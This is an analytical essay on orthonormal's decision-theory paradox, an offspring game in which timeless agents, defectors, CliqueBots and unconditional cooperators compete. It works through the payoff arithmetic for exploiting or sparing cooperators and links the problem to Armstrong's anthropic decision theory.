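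One early suggestion was that the TDT programs could defect against everyone whenever somebody submitted a CDT program, which would give the designer a reason to submit something else. A critic replied that a CDT agent might instead arise from a random mutation, which incentives don't affect. But in the offspring game, the timeless agents don't need to deter anyone, because they can recognise the defectors and stop giving them children.

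### Removing the defectors

If timeless agents cooperate only when all three players are timeless, each timeless agent has 6 children with probability p² and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 4p². Defectors always have 2. Timeless agents now average more children than defectors whatever their share of the population, so their share rises towards 100% and their payoff towards 6.

They pay for this at first. A timeless agent meets exactly one other with probability 2p(1 − p), and by refusing to cooperate in that case it has 2 children instead of 3. The average cost is therefore 2p(1 − p) of a child, which is greatest at equal shares, where the payoff drops from 3.5 to 3. If Omega plays out one whole generation at a time, starting from equal shares, the exclusive policy gives these results:

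| Generation | Timeless share | Children per timeless agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 3.44 |
| 3 | 72% | 4.08 |
| 4 | 84% | 4.82 |
| 5 | 93% | 5.44 |
| 6 | 97% | 5.78 |

Under the original policy, the shares would have stayed equal and each timeless agent would have had 3.5 children in every generation. Under the exclusive policy, timeless agents average more children than that from the third generation on, but they don't make up for the early losses until the fourth. After three generations, a timeless agent has on average 3 × 3.44 × 4.08 ≈ 42 descendants, against 3.5³ ≈ 43 under the original policy. After four, it has about 203, against 150.

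The agents can shorten this delay if they know when the game will end. In the last generation, having fewer defectors in the population no longer helps anyone, so the timeless agents might as well take the third child in mixed groups. If they do this in a game of three generations, the average rises to about 46, which is enough to make excluding defectors worthwhile, though it isn't worthwhile in a game of two.

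The exclusive policy also works poorly for timeless agents while they are rare. When they make up 1% of the population, a timeless agent hardly ever meets two others of its kind, so if it refuses to cooperate when it meets only one, it has almost the same number of children as a defector. Below a share of about 23%, the original policy gives timeless agents more children and makes their share grow faster. Far-sighted agents that started out rare would cooperate in mixed groups at first and become exclusive later.

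The defectors' share can shrink without anyone killing them. They still have 2 children each, so their numbers double every generation, and their share shrinks only because the timeless agents multiply faster. Still, the timeless agents accept a loss now to change whom their descendants will meet, as a farming agent does. The difference is that the players the timeless agents want fewer of are exploiting them.

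One pair refusing alone would lose a child each for almost nothing, so the policy pays only because all timeless agents decide alike.

### Children or descendants

Orthonormal gave his own resolution in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* in September 2011. He admitted to a sleight of hand in judging the timeless agents by their long-term success when he had stipulated that each cared only about its immediate children. Letting defectors free-ride maximises the number of those children but leaves later generations with many defectors to play against. Several readers had seen this at once. One remarked that the agents would also make more paperclips if they all became paperclip maximisers, and that this was equally irrelevant to the goal orthonormal had given them.

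If the agents care about distant descendants instead, he argued, they will cooperate only when all three players are timeless, and will displace the defectors. They also have at least an even chance against CliqueBots. Each type then cooperates only with its own kind, with payoffs per player of 2 + 4y² and 2 + 4z², so whichever is more common wins. In a footnote, he acknowledged that this is only a heuristic, since agents may expect the game to end soon or may discount the future heavily. He added that timeless agents can extend cooperation to other decision theories, whereas CliqueBots defect against all of them and so do worse in a more mixed population.

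According to another footnote, the puzzle depends on the payoffs being children. If Omega handed out units of utility instead, taking the most in each game would also be best in the long run, because the defectors' winnings wouldn't affect who played in later games.

The essay uses the puzzle to defend consequentialism, the view that one should choose acts by their consequences. In a familiar objection, a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy traveller and save five patients with his organs. Orthonormal replies that a timeless surgeon would refuse even if the killing would stay secret. If timeless surgeons killed travellers, other people could work this out and would avoid their hospitals. The surgeon's policy affects who comes to the hospital, much as the timeless agents' policy affects whom they meet.

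A commenter under *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key* thought that short-sightedness was only half of the problem. The type with the largest share of the population wins the puzzle, but even an agent that cares about all its descendants is trying to maximise their number, not their share. Suppose one policy gives timeless agents X descendants and the whole population, and another gives them X + 1 descendants but only a minority of the population. The second counts as a defeat in the puzzle, although it gives the agents more of what they want.

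In orthonormal's game, an agent excludes defectors if it cares about either later generations or its type's share of the population, so the commenter's distinction changes little until the last generation. In that generation, if the types start with equal shares, an agent that wants descendants takes 3.5 children instead of 3. An agent that wants the largest share takes 3, because its type then makes up 60% of the population instead of 50%.

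### Does Omega draw one trio at a time?

The commenter Douglas Knight noticed that the puzzle's rules can also be read in two ways. Omega might divide the whole population into threes, let them all play, and make their children the next generation. Or it might draw a single trio and put their children into the pool before drawing the next trio.

If Omega plays out whole generations, an agent that wants only to have children of its own can ignore how its policy affects later generations, because it plays once, against members of its own generation. The original calculation is then correct.

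If Omega draws one trio at a time, an agent may have to wait for its turn while others reproduce. The players it eventually meets may be the children of earlier players, and the number of defectors among them depends on how earlier timeless agents behaved. Knight objected that an agent therefore can't work out its best move from a single trio. It has to predict how the whole population will develop under each policy to know which gives it more children.

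Orthonormal replied that he had meant the second reading. With equal shares and the original policy, each draw replaces three players with 10.5 children on average. By the time the population has doubled, about 76% of the original agents are still waiting to be drawn, but they make up only 38% of the pool, so most of the players they might meet were born after the game began.

This reverses the result. In a large population that starts with equal shares, a timeless agent present at the start would rather have every timeless agent exclude defectors, even if it wants only children of its own and has no interest in its grandchildren. Under the original policy, the shares stay equal and it can expect 3.5 children whenever its turn comes. Under the exclusive policy, it can expect 2 + 4p² children, where p is the timeless share at its turn. This share rises as the agent waits, and the expected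 number of children averages about 4.4 over all the times at which Omega might draw it.

Knight roughly estimated that in a timeless population with a single defector, cooperating in mixed groups would probably remain best, though he called one of his assumptions ridiculous. His claim that the answer depends on how much the agent values each additional child is better supported. In a variant he proposed, a defector always gets one child, while cooperation in the Nth trio is worth N children. If everyone cooperates, the population grows so fast that Omega may never reach a given agent. Sufficiently cautious timeless agents would therefore all defect, even if the whole population were timeless, because each would then be sure of having one child.

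Orthonormal conceded that his simple calculation was not enough, and compared the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, whose policy decides whether it ever reaches the city. It is less clear whether TDT would choose the exclusive policy. A UDT agent compares the policies from before the draw and prefers 4.4 children to 3.5. A TDT agent that finds itself with one copy and one defector already knows whom it faces, and cooperating now gives it 3 children instead of 2. Orthonormal had a similar worry, since TDT doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. The earliest players gain nothing by holding back, and if they don't, it is uncertain why the next ones should.

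A commenter then pointed out that an agent of this kind wants whatever mixture of opponents will give it the most children when its turn comes, and wants fewer defectors only if that helps. If the other players were unconditional cooperators, he suggested, timeless agents might farm them, or even drive themselves to extinction to leave more cooperators for each remaining timeless agent to exploit. He added that he had not checked the example carefully.

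## A population of timeless agents and unconditional cooperators

Another participant called the suggestion "a seriously sick idea", but doubted there was any way to both set up such a favourable match and exploit it. Neither worked through an example in that exchange. The figures below come from applying orthonormal's rules to a population of timeless agents and unconditional cooperators, and no commenter has vouched for them.

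The doubt is reasonable, because timeless agents gain from cooperators only by exploiting them, which leaves fewer cooperators relative to timeless agents in the next generation.

### Three players at a time

A timeless agent that meets two cooperators receives 3 children from each of them whatever it does. If it defects, it adds 2 of its own and has 8. Each cooperator then has only the 3 children it receives from the other cooperator.

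With two timeless agents and one cooperator, the timeless agents do better by cooperating. They make the same choice, so if they defect, each gains 2 children but loses the 3 it would have received from the other, and has 5 instead of 6. They therefore cooperate, and the cooperator also has 6 children. Orthonormal missed this at first. He told a reader that cooperating with an unconditional cooperator would throw away utility, then apologised and said he had been thinking of two-player games.

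| Players | Each timeless agent if they cooperate | Each timeless agent if they defect | Each cooperator, once the timeless agents choose the better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three timeless agents | 6 | 2 | – |
| Two timeless agents, one cooperator | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| One timeless agent, two cooperators | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Three cooperators | – | – | 6 |

A timeless agent exploits cooperators only when it is in a trio with two of them. The trio then has 14 children instead of 18, because the timeless agent gains 2 and the cooperators lose 6 between them.

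### How the shares move

Let p again be the timeless agents' share of a large population. A timeless agent has 8 children if it meets two cooperators, which happens with probability (1 − p)², and 6 otherwise. It therefore has 6 + 2(1 − p)² children on average.

A cooperator has 3 children if the other two players are one timeless agent and one cooperator, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). In every other trio it has 6, so its average is 6 − 6p(1 − p).

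The temptation arises because, by these formulas, timeless agents have more children when they are a small minority. When they are very rare, almost every one of them meets two cooperators and has 8 children, but when they are very common, they have barely more than 6.

Myopic play, however, keeps making that minority larger. A timeless agent's lead over a cooperator is 2(1 − p)(1 + 2p), which is positive as long as any cooperators are left. If Omega plays out whole generations and the timeless agents begin as 1% of the population, they fare as follows:

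| Generation | Timeless share | Children per timeless agent | Children per cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7.96 | 5.94 |
| 5 | 3% | 7.87 | 5.81 |
| 10 | 14% | 7.48 | 5.28 |
| 15 | 51% | 6.48 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 81% | 6.07 | 5.08 |

For twelve generations the timeless agents average more than 7 children each. By the twentieth generation they have lost almost all of their advantage, although many cooperators remain.

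The cooperators' share of the population tends to zero, but their number keeps growing. They do worst when the shares are equal, and even then they have 4.5 children each, so their number grows at least 4.5-fold each generation. Their share falls more and more slowly, because a rare cooperator is usually grouped with two timeless agents, who cooperate, and it suffers only if the trio includes a second cooperator. The cooperators' share is 19% at generation 20 and takes nearly another hundred generations to fall to 1%.

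Unconditional defectors would be much worse for the cooperators than timeless agents are. A defector always has 2 more children than a cooperator would have had in its place, whatever the population's mix of defectors and cooperators. Defectors take over quickly and end up with 2 children each, whereas timeless agents end up with 6 each because they cooperate with one another.

### Why a standing herd cannot beat universal cooperation

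If timeless agents leave lone pairs of cooperators alone and nobody defects, every player of either type has 6 children, so the cooperators' share of the population stays the same. Timeless agents therefore can't increase that share through restraint, in the way a farmer expects to enlarge a herd by not slaughtering animals for a year.

Timeless agents might still hope to hold the shares at some favourable level and exploit the cooperators indefinitely. A short argument rules out any profit from this:

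1. If the shares stay constant from one generation to the next, both types must have the same average number of children. Otherwise the more fertile type would gain ground.
2. An unconditional cooperator gives itself nothing. All its children come from the other two players, who can give it at most 3 each, so it never has more than 6.
3. The timeless agents therefore can't average more than 6 either.
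4. They would have had 6 if everyone had cooperated.

Steady exploitation leaves the timeless agents strictly worse off. If they keep exploiting some fraction of the cooperators, the cooperators average less than 6, and the timeless agents must also average less than 6 if population shares are to stay constant. They therefore have to lose in some trios what they take from cooperators in others.

Alternating between sparing cooperators and exploiting them doesn't help either. Suppose the ratio of timeless agents to cooperators moves back and forth between 1:10 and 1:1. Over a hundred generations, the timeless agents' numbers can then grow by at most ten times the factor by which the cooperators' numbers grow, and the cooperators can at most multiply by six each generation. Spread over the hundred generations, that tenfold advantage makes the timeless agents' growth rate 2.3% higher than the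 cooperators'. Over a thousand generations, the difference is 0.23%, so it disappears in the long run.

The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 2 and 3. If cooperating gave each of the others *b* children, a cooperator could never have more than 2*b*, which is also what everyone gets under universal cooperation. The argument also holds for the ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma with points as offspring. An unconditional cooperator gets at most 2, so if population shares stay constant, its exploiter can't average more than 2 either.

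The argument depends on children being the same type of agent as their parents and on nobody adding or removing players by other means. If new cooperators kept arriving from outside, their share could stay constant even though they had fewer children, and the first step of the argument would fail. The limit would also disappear if the payoffs were money instead of children, since a lone timeless agent among cooperators could then get 8 in every game.

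### What a temporary harvest is worth

Constant shares are a strong condition, and the population in the table above doesn't meet it. Timeless agents that start out rare do very well for a dozen generations. The limit on steady farming doesn't determine how much they can gain before the cooperators become scarce, or whether they would gain more by showing some restraint at first.

For agents that want as many distant descendants as possible, each cooperator counts as exactly one third of a timeless agent. When a timeless agent exploits two cooperators, it gains 2 children and they lose 6 in total, which count as 2 timeless agents. The weighted total therefore grows exactly sixfold in each generation, just as it would if everyone cooperated.

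No other policy makes the weighted total grow faster, and some make it grow more slowly. For example, if two timeless agents defect against a lone cooperator, they lose one child each and the cooperator loses 6, so the total falls by 4. If three timeless agents defect against one another, they lose 12.

Under myopic play, timeless agents eventually make up almost all of the weighted total. A population of 100 timeless agents and 100 cooperators starts with a weighted total of 133⅓. In the distant future, the timeless agents will have a third more descendants than they would have had under universal cooperation, which is the most they can gain by any policy.

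The gain depends heavily on how many cooperators there are at the start. One timeless agent among 99 cooperators starts with a weighted total of 34, so it ends up with 34 times as many descendants as it would have had by cooperating. Ninety timeless agents with 10 cooperators gain less than 4%. The gain is one-off in every case, because once the cooperators are scarce, the timeless agents grow sixfold per generation, which they could have done from the start.

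Orthonormal used payoffs of 200 and 201 to make the defectors' advantage larger. With these payoffs, the exploiter's gain rises to 200 children, which is still finite, and its two victims lose 402. A cooperator then counts as just under half of a timeless agent.

So an agent that cares about the distant future has a good reason to exploit cooperators, but no reason to farm them by leaving them alone first, because that can't do better than myopic play in the long run.

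The original suggestion, however, concerned an agent that wants only children of its own but may have to wait while Omega draws one trio at a time. It therefore wants plenty of cooperators in the pool when its turn comes. If timeless agents start as half of a large population and exploit every lone pair they meet, a timeless agent present at the start can expect about 6.17 children, averaged over all the times at which Omega might draw it, compared with 6 if everyone cooperated.

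Suppose instead that the timeless agents start exploiting cooperators only after half of the original players have had their turn. Those that play before then have 6 children each. The shares haven't changed by that point, so those still waiting can expect 6.17, the same as they could have at the beginning. At the start, an agent following this policy can therefore expect about 6.08. Waiting doesn't increase the gain from exploitation, and the agents that play early get none of it.

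Weaker forms of restraint fail for the same reason. If the timeless agents exploit only every second pair, for instance, the population shares change in the same way but half as fast. Cooperators stay common for longer, but each agent drawn in the meantime gains only half as much on average. The total gain from exploitation is the same but takes twice as long to collect, so more of it goes to agents born after the game began. An agent present at the start therefore prefers to exploit immediately. An agent that might equally well belong to a later generation could judge differently, because later timeless agents are far more numerous and face whatever mix of agents the earlier ones left.

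### Thinning their own ranks

Timeless agents can't raise the cooperators' share by showing them restraint, so if they want a higher share of cooperators, they must have fewer children than the cooperators do. The commenter suggested that timeless agents might even drive themselves to extinction. Under the rules, they could move towards this by defecting against one another when three of them meet, which gives them 2 children each instead of 6.

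First suppose that the timeless agents do only this and leave the cooperators alone. A cooperator then has 6 children in every trio, and a timeless agent averages 6 − 4p². The timeless share falls very slowly, because the method works only when three timeless agents meet, which happens less often as they become rarer. If they start as half of the population, they fall to a tenth in about 85 generations.

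At that point, a timeless agent that starts exploiting cooperators can expect 7.62 children, rather than the 6.5 it could have had at equal shares. But there are only a ninth as many timeless agents as there would have been if they had cooperated. Even if they exploit cooperators from then on, they will end up with only a third as many descendants as they would have had by exploiting them from the beginning.

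The timeless agents could instead both reduce their own numbers and exploit pairs of cooperators. A timeless agent then has 2 children if it meets two of its own kind, 6 if it meets one, and 8 if it meets none. Its average is 2p² + 12p(1 − p) + 8(1 − p)², or 8 − 4p − 2p². A cooperator still averages 6 − 6p(1 − p). The two averages are equal when 4p² − p − 1 = 0, which gives p = (1 + √17)/8, or about 0.64.

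Below that share, the timeless agents have more children than the cooperators, and above it they have fewer, so the population settles there. The cooperators remain 36% of the population, and the timeless agents exploit them indefinitely.

At these shares, both types average only about 4.6 children, compared with 6 under universal cooperation. A timeless agent has 8 children in only about one game in eight. In about two games in five, it meets two other timeless agents and gives up 4 children to keep the population of unconditional cooperators at its present size.

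If the timeless agents defect in only one in ten of the trios made up entirely of timeless agents, they settle at 94% of the population and average about 5.7 children. The less they reduce their own numbers this way, the closer their average gets to 6, but it never reaches 6 while they keep exploiting a constant share of cooperators. If they defect against everyone, they always have 2 more children than the cooperators, so the cooperators die out and the timeless agents' average falls to 2.

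An agent waiting for Omega to draw it does not gain by thinning the timeless population. Starting from equal shares, if the timeless share is reduced by one percentage point, an agent present at that moment loses an average of 0.04 of a child, because it may be one of those that have to defect against their own kind. If it is still waiting afterwards, it will meet slightly more cooperators, but its prospects improve by less than 0.01 of a child in total. The loss exceeds the gain at every other share too.

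The doubt that timeless agents could both set up a favourable match and exploit it was therefore justified for this game. They can exploit a favourable mixture that they happen to find, and they can maintain a worse one indefinitely, but they lose more by creating a better one than they gain from it.

### Would cooperators help against CliqueBots?

An earlier, separate dispute concerned a population that also contained CliqueBots. In a comment on the original puzzle, a reader argued that timeless agents would beat CliqueBots if unconditional cooperators were also present. Orthonormal replied that the cooperators would die out first, and then the timeless agents would too. The reader explained that he meant timeless agents that cared about all their descendants, and orthonormal accepted the point. Orthonormal later credited the example to "Jack" in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*.

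Jack's timeless agents play almost exactly as CliqueBots do. They cooperate when all three players are timeless and defect whenever a CliqueBot is present. A timeless agent also defects when the other two players are unconditional cooperators. The one difference is that two timeless agents cooperate when the third player is an unconditional cooperator, and have 6 children each, while two CliqueBots in the same position defect and have 5 each.

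Let c, y and z be the shares of cooperators, timeless agents and CliqueBots. A timeless agent's lead over a CliqueBot is 4(y² − z²) + 2cy. The first term favours the more common of these two types, since each does well when it meets its own kind. The second term always favours the timeless agents, so if the two types are equally common, even a small number of cooperators puts the timeless agents ahead.

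Starting with a third of the population each, the three types develop as follows:

| Generation | Timeless agents | CliqueBots | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 41.5% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 75.9% | 22.2% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 97.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Jack expected the cooperators to disappear and leave more timeless agents than CliqueBots. In this example, timeless agents do come to outnumber CliqueBots, but so do the cooperators. Once timeless agents are in the majority, a cooperator usually meets two of them and has 6 children, while a CliqueBot that meets two of them has 2.

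Orthonormal's first answer is correct for the short-sighted agents of his original puzzle, which also cooperate in front of a CliqueBot. If the three types start in equal numbers, CliqueBots average 5.1 children, timeless agents 4.9 and cooperators 2.7. CliqueBots always average at least 2 more children than cooperators, so the cooperators' share shrinks to nothing. The timeless agents then lose to the CliqueBots, as in the original puzzle.

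The cooperators also help Jack's timeless agents fairly little. If cooperators make up half of the population, the timeless agents win when they start with 24% and the CliqueBots with 26%. If the timeless agents start with 23% and the CliqueBots with 27%, the CliqueBots win, because the cooperators become scarce before the timeless agents have caught up.

CliqueBots could also copy this strategy. One commenter proposed a "CliqueBot++" that would cooperate with its own kind and with anything it didn't consider a serious rival. Two of these would cooperate in front of an unconditional cooperator, just as two timeless agents do. Neither type would then have an advantage if their numbers were equal, and otherwise the more common type would win.

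Cooperators are useful here as company for pairs of timeless agents, but farming cooperators doesn't pay off for the timeless agents that start with 23%. If they spare lone pairs of cooperators so that the stock lasts until they have overtaken the CliqueBots, their own average in the first generation falls from 5.44 children to 4.94, while the CliqueBots go on exploiting every pair they meet and average 5.29. After one generation of restraint, more cooperators remain than otherwise would, but the timeless agents have fallen too far behind for the extra cooperators to save them.

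## What the agent counts, and when it chooses

Whether a timeless agent has a reason to farm cooperators depends on how it counts children across agents and on what it knows when it picks its policy. The commenter who suggested farming, in the discussion under *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key*, supposed that the agent wants as many exploitable opponents as possible "for each instance where there's a TDT agent in the round". This goal is an average over timeless agents and doesn't depend on how many there are, so the agent loses nothing if most of its own kind never exist.

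### Average and total

Under myopic play, a timeless agent among cooperators has 6 + 2(1 − p)² children on average, where p is the share of players who are timeless. A player drawn at random is timeless with probability p, so timeless agents have p(6 + 2(1 − p)²) children on average per player Omega draws.

| Timeless share | Children per timeless agent | Timeless agents' children per player drawn |
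|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.96 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 7.62 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 7.13 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 6.50 | 3.25 |
| 75% | 6.13 | 4.59 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The timeless agents' average approaches 8 children as they become rare, but by then almost every player drawn is another kind of agent. Each additional percentage point of timeless agents lowers their average by at most 0.04 children and raises their total per player drawn by at least 0.05.

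Utilitarians face a similar choice when they compare populations of different sizes. A total utilitarian prefers the population with the most total well-being, and an average utilitarian prefers the one with the most per person. If well-being were measured by number of children, the average utilitarian would prefer one person with 8 children to a million people with 6 each.

Unlike a utilitarian, however, a timeless agent in this game counts only its own kind. An agent that averaged over all players and valued the cooperators' children as much as its own would never exploit anyone, because exploiting a pair of cooperators reduces the trio's children from 18 to 14. An agent that valued only timeless agents' children but divided them by the number of all players would maximise the right-hand column of the table, and so would want its own kind to be common. Being rare is an advantage only if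 the agent averages over timeless agents alone.

### When the number of copies varies

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that agents can agree on every relevant probability and still choose differently because they add up payoffs across copies differently. In one of his cases, somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one agent on heads, or two identical agents in separate rooms on tails. Each agent can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. The agents cannot tell which room they are in, so on tails they both buy or both refuse.

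Suppose the coupon costs £x. An agent that wants the greatest total for all copies loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails. Its expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, so it buys at any price below £2/3. An agent that wants the highest average also loses x on heads but gains only 1 − x on tails, because the total is divided between two copies. Its expected gain is 1/2 − x, so it buys only below £1/2.

Selfish agents could do either, depending on how selfishness is defined. Armstrong calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that on heads each is equally likely to be the one created. If Beauty is "physically" selfish, she cares only about herself, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. She loses x with probability ¼ and gains 1 − x with probability ½, so she buys at prices below £2/3, like the agent that wants the greatest total. If she is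 "psychologically" selfish, she also cares about Snow White when Snow White exists alone. Her probability of losing x is then ½, so she buys only below 50p. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that could change their own definition of it would have a motive to do so.

This is a problem for the offspring game, because *Decision theory paradox*, the post in which orthonormal set out the rules, stipulates "maximal selfishness" but doesn't specify how an agent should value a policy under which it is never born. An agent that gives such a policy no value will rank policies by total, while one that puts itself in the place of whichever timeless agents do exist will rank them by average. Armstrong's own cases don't decide between these readings, since a coin determines how many copies there are, whereas in the offspring game the agents' policy does.

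His treatment of outsiders matches the right-hand column of the table. If the average includes Ω other people whom the bet doesn't affect, the highest price worth paying is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds. That is 50p with no outsiders, about 65p with ten, and close to £2/3 with a great many. The more outsiders an agent includes in its average, the more it behaves like one that maximises a total.

Averaging also distorts bets about survival. In a simple version of Armstrong's example, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If it survives, a trillion people will ever live, and otherwise 100 billion. An average utilitarian can choose between a bet that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The bets are equally likely to pay, but the agent values the coin bet 5.5 times as much, because it might pay out in the smaller population, where a pound raises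 the average by more. The agent chooses as if it expected extinction, although it doesn't. Armstrong calls this a quirk of its preferences. A timeless agent that averages over its own kind has a similar quirk, which can give it a reason to keep their number small.

### A game of two generations

The figures in the rest of this section are original arithmetic based on orthonormal's rules, and neither he nor Armstrong works out these cases. Suppose that a large population starts with equal numbers of timeless agents and cooperators, and that Omega plays out two whole generations and then stops. In the second generation, the timeless agents have nothing left to save cooperators for, so they play myopically. In the first, they can follow one of three policies:

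- Exploit: play myopically, defecting against every lone pair of cooperators.
- Spare: cooperate in every trio.
- Thin: cooperate with cooperators, but defect when all three players are timeless.

| First-generation policy | Children per founder | Timeless share in generation 2 | Children per timeless agent in generation 2 | Average over both generations | Grandchildren per founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
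| Exploit | 6.5 | 59% | 6.33 | 6.36 | 41.2 |
| Spare | 6.0 | 50% | 6.50 | 6.43 | 39.0 |
| Thin | 5.0 | 45% | 6.60 | 6.33 | 33.0 |

The average counts every timeless agent once. Under the first policy, for example, a founder has 6.5 children and 41.2 grandchildren. That makes 47.7 births to 7.5 parents (the founder and its children), or 6.36 births per parent.

Sparing the cooperators gives the best average, but exploiting them gives the most grandchildren. A founder that spares them has half a child fewer. Its six remaining children have 0.17 more children each, which adds about one grandchild, but the missing half-child would have added 3.2. The founder therefore ends up with 2.2 fewer grandchildren. This loss lowers the total but not the average, because the average only includes agents that are born.

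Thinning gives the worst result on both counts. Compared with sparing, each founder has one fewer child under thinning, and each second-generation agent has only a tenth of a child more. Founders make up a sixth of all the timeless agents who play under this policy, so their loss outweighs the later gain even in the average.

In longer games, the founders are a much smaller fraction of the total, and thinning can give the highest average. With three generations, the average is 6.24 if the timeless agents exploit cooperators throughout and 6.42 if they spare them until the last generation. It rises to 6.47 if they thin their own ranks in the first generation, spare cooperators in the second and exploit them in the third. The number of great-grandchildren per founder falls from 256 under constant exploitation to 234 with sparing and 198 with thinning.

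The effect grows with the number of generations. In a game of a hundred generations, the timeless agents could reduce their share of the population to a tenth over the first 85, spare cooperators for the next 14, and exploit them in the last. Their average would be about 7.35, compared with 6.42 if they only spared cooperators until the last generation and barely more than 6 if they exploited them throughout. The gain comes from the last generation, which contains about five sixths of all the timeless agents in the game. Reducing their share first leaves that generation with only a ninth as many timeless agents as sparing alone would.

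So the commenter's suspicion was correct for the average he described, provided the game is long enough and the agents know when it will end. Timeless agents do better on average because most of those that might have existed never come into existence.

### Whether the agent knows its generation

Comparing policies from outside the game doesn't show that any agent will carry out the best one. In the two-generation game, the founders lose by sparing cooperators, and all the benefit goes to the next generation. A founder that cares only about having children of its own and meets two cooperators can have 8 children by exploiting them or 6 by sparing them.

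If a TDT agent knows that it is a founder, it treats this as settled and exploits the pair. The other founders decide the same way, so if it held back, they would too, but it would not benefit, because the first generation plays before the shares can change. This is the same worry orthonormal raised about the earliest players. Parfit's hitchhiker gets his life in return for paying, but the founders would get nothing for holding back, because their descendants cannot do anything for them in return.

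Founders who didn't know their generation would still have no reason to spare cooperators. Omega could easily leave them in doubt, since it wipes the players' memories before each game, but timeless agents would then have to treat cooperators the same way in both generations. They would average 6.36 children if they always exploited cooperators and 6 if they always spared them. Sparing cooperators is useful only if somebody exploits them later, so agents that farm have to be able to tell the generations apart. A selfish TDT agent that can tell them apart has no reason to spare cooperators in the first generation.

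This problem arises only for selfish agents. If a TDT agent wants the highest average for all timeless agents, finding out that it is a founder doesn't change its goal, and it spares the cooperators. If it wants the most descendants, it exploits them, as it would have planned to do before the game. A UDT agent with either of these goals makes the same choice:

| What a founder wants | TDT, knowing its generation | UDT |
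|---|---|---|
| Most children of its own | Exploit | Depends on its prior |
| Highest average for timeless agents | Spare | Spare |
| Most descendants | Exploit | Exploit |

### Which agent might it have been?

A selfish goal is hard to state in UDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's utility function ranks whole histories of the programs it cares about. In the two-generation game, one such history contains the same timeless program running in many bodies, and nothing in it marks one of them as "me". *Another attempt to explain UDT* tells the agent to reason on the assumption that "You're all your copies at once." Turning "I want children of my own" into a ranking of histories requires deciding how much weight to give each body.

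Indexical values, which depend on who or where the agent is, are not reflectively consistent. Wei Dai lists this among the problems that updateless decision theory has brought to light in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. A selfish agent that doesn't yet know its generation may want all founders to spare cooperators, but once it learns that it is a founder, it wants cooperators to be exploited. It would therefore have wanted to bind itself in advance.

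Suppose that a selfish UDT agent assigns a fixed probability to being a founder, and otherwise expects to be in the second generation. If that probability is above 25%, its expected number of children is highest when founders exploit cooperators. Between 9% and 25%, it is highest when founders spare cooperators. Below 9%, it is highest when founders reduce their own numbers, because the agent is then so unlikely to be one of the founders who bear the loss.

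There are at least three ways of choosing this probability:

- Each generation is equally likely. The agent has an even chance of being a founder, so it exploits cooperators and expects 6.42 children, compared with 6.25 if it spares them.
- Each timeless agent that will exist is equally likely. The agent then maximises the average, so it spares cooperators and expects 6.43.
- Each timeless agent that might exist under any of the policies is equally likely, and those that are never born have no children. The agent then maximises the total, so it exploits cooperators. It expects 6.36 children, compared with 6.00 for sparing and 5.06 for thinning.

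Under the second method, the probability of being a founder depends on the policy that founders choose. One timeless agent in 7.5 is a founder if founders exploit cooperators, one in 7 if they spare them, and one in 6 if they remove some of them. A UDT agent is supposed to judge every policy by a prior that it already has, but here it can't work out the prior until it has chosen the policy.

The second and third methods resemble two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if it were a random member of the observers that actually exist in its world. Under the self-indication assumption, it reasons as if it were a random member of all the observers that might exist, so it favours worlds with more of them. Armstrong doubts that long-run frequencies can decide between these rules. Suppose an experiment tosses a coin and creates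 two agents on tails and one on heads. Over many repetitions, half of the trials come up tails, but two thirds of the agents are in a tails trial. An agent's record of correct guesses therefore depends on whether one counts trials or agents.

His own theory uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign, such as one half for the coin, and requires the agent to specify how it values its copies. He describes it as the version of UDT and FDT for problems of this kind. In the offspring game, it would give a definite answer for an agent that cares about the average or the total. For a selfish agent, the dispute would be about what selfishness means instead of about probabilities. That seems to describe the problem more accurately, but it doesn't solve it.

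What a CDT agent believes about its own position can also affect what it does. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem may be a simulation that the predictor is running. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box for the real agent. This gives a CDT agent a reason to take one box, provided the simulation cares about what the real agent gets.

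A similar doubt about its position would not persuade a selfish CDT agent to spare cooperators, because its restraint helps only others if it is a founder and comes too late to help anyone if it belongs to the second generation. It would have to care about the agents that come after it, and in that case it wouldn't need the doubt.

### Timeless agents that are not copies

In all of these calculations, the timeless agents of a generation decide as one. Suppose instead that there are four brands of timeless agent, each making up an eighth of the population, and that the other half are cooperators. The brands cooperate with one another whenever a trio contains at least two timeless agents, but each decides separately whether its founders will exploit lone pairs of cooperators. Each wants the highest average for its own brand over two generations. A single brand can expect the following averages:

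| | The other three brands spare | The other three brands exploit |
|---|---|---|
| This brand spares | 6.43 | 6.32 |
| This brand exploits | 6.46 | 6.36 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the brands, in which exploiting the cooperators counts as defecting. A brand that holds back alone bears the whole loss from doing so, but most of the extra cooperators go to its rivals. Farming would therefore require cooperation between the brands as well as within them.

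Armstrong's theory allows for some cooperation between agents that are not identical. His agents look for a "self-confirming linking", a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if they all believe it. "We will all spare the cooperators" could be one, since agents that accept it as a premise would prefer sparing to the alternatives it leaves open. But Armstrong says the theory is incomplete without an agreed method of dividing the gains. In this game, each brand would prefer to exploit the cooperators while the other three spare them. If those three acted together, they would still rather spare the cooperators (for an average of 6.39) than join in (6.36). Each brand therefore has an incentive to commit to exploitation before the others do, and if all four commit, they get 6.36 each.

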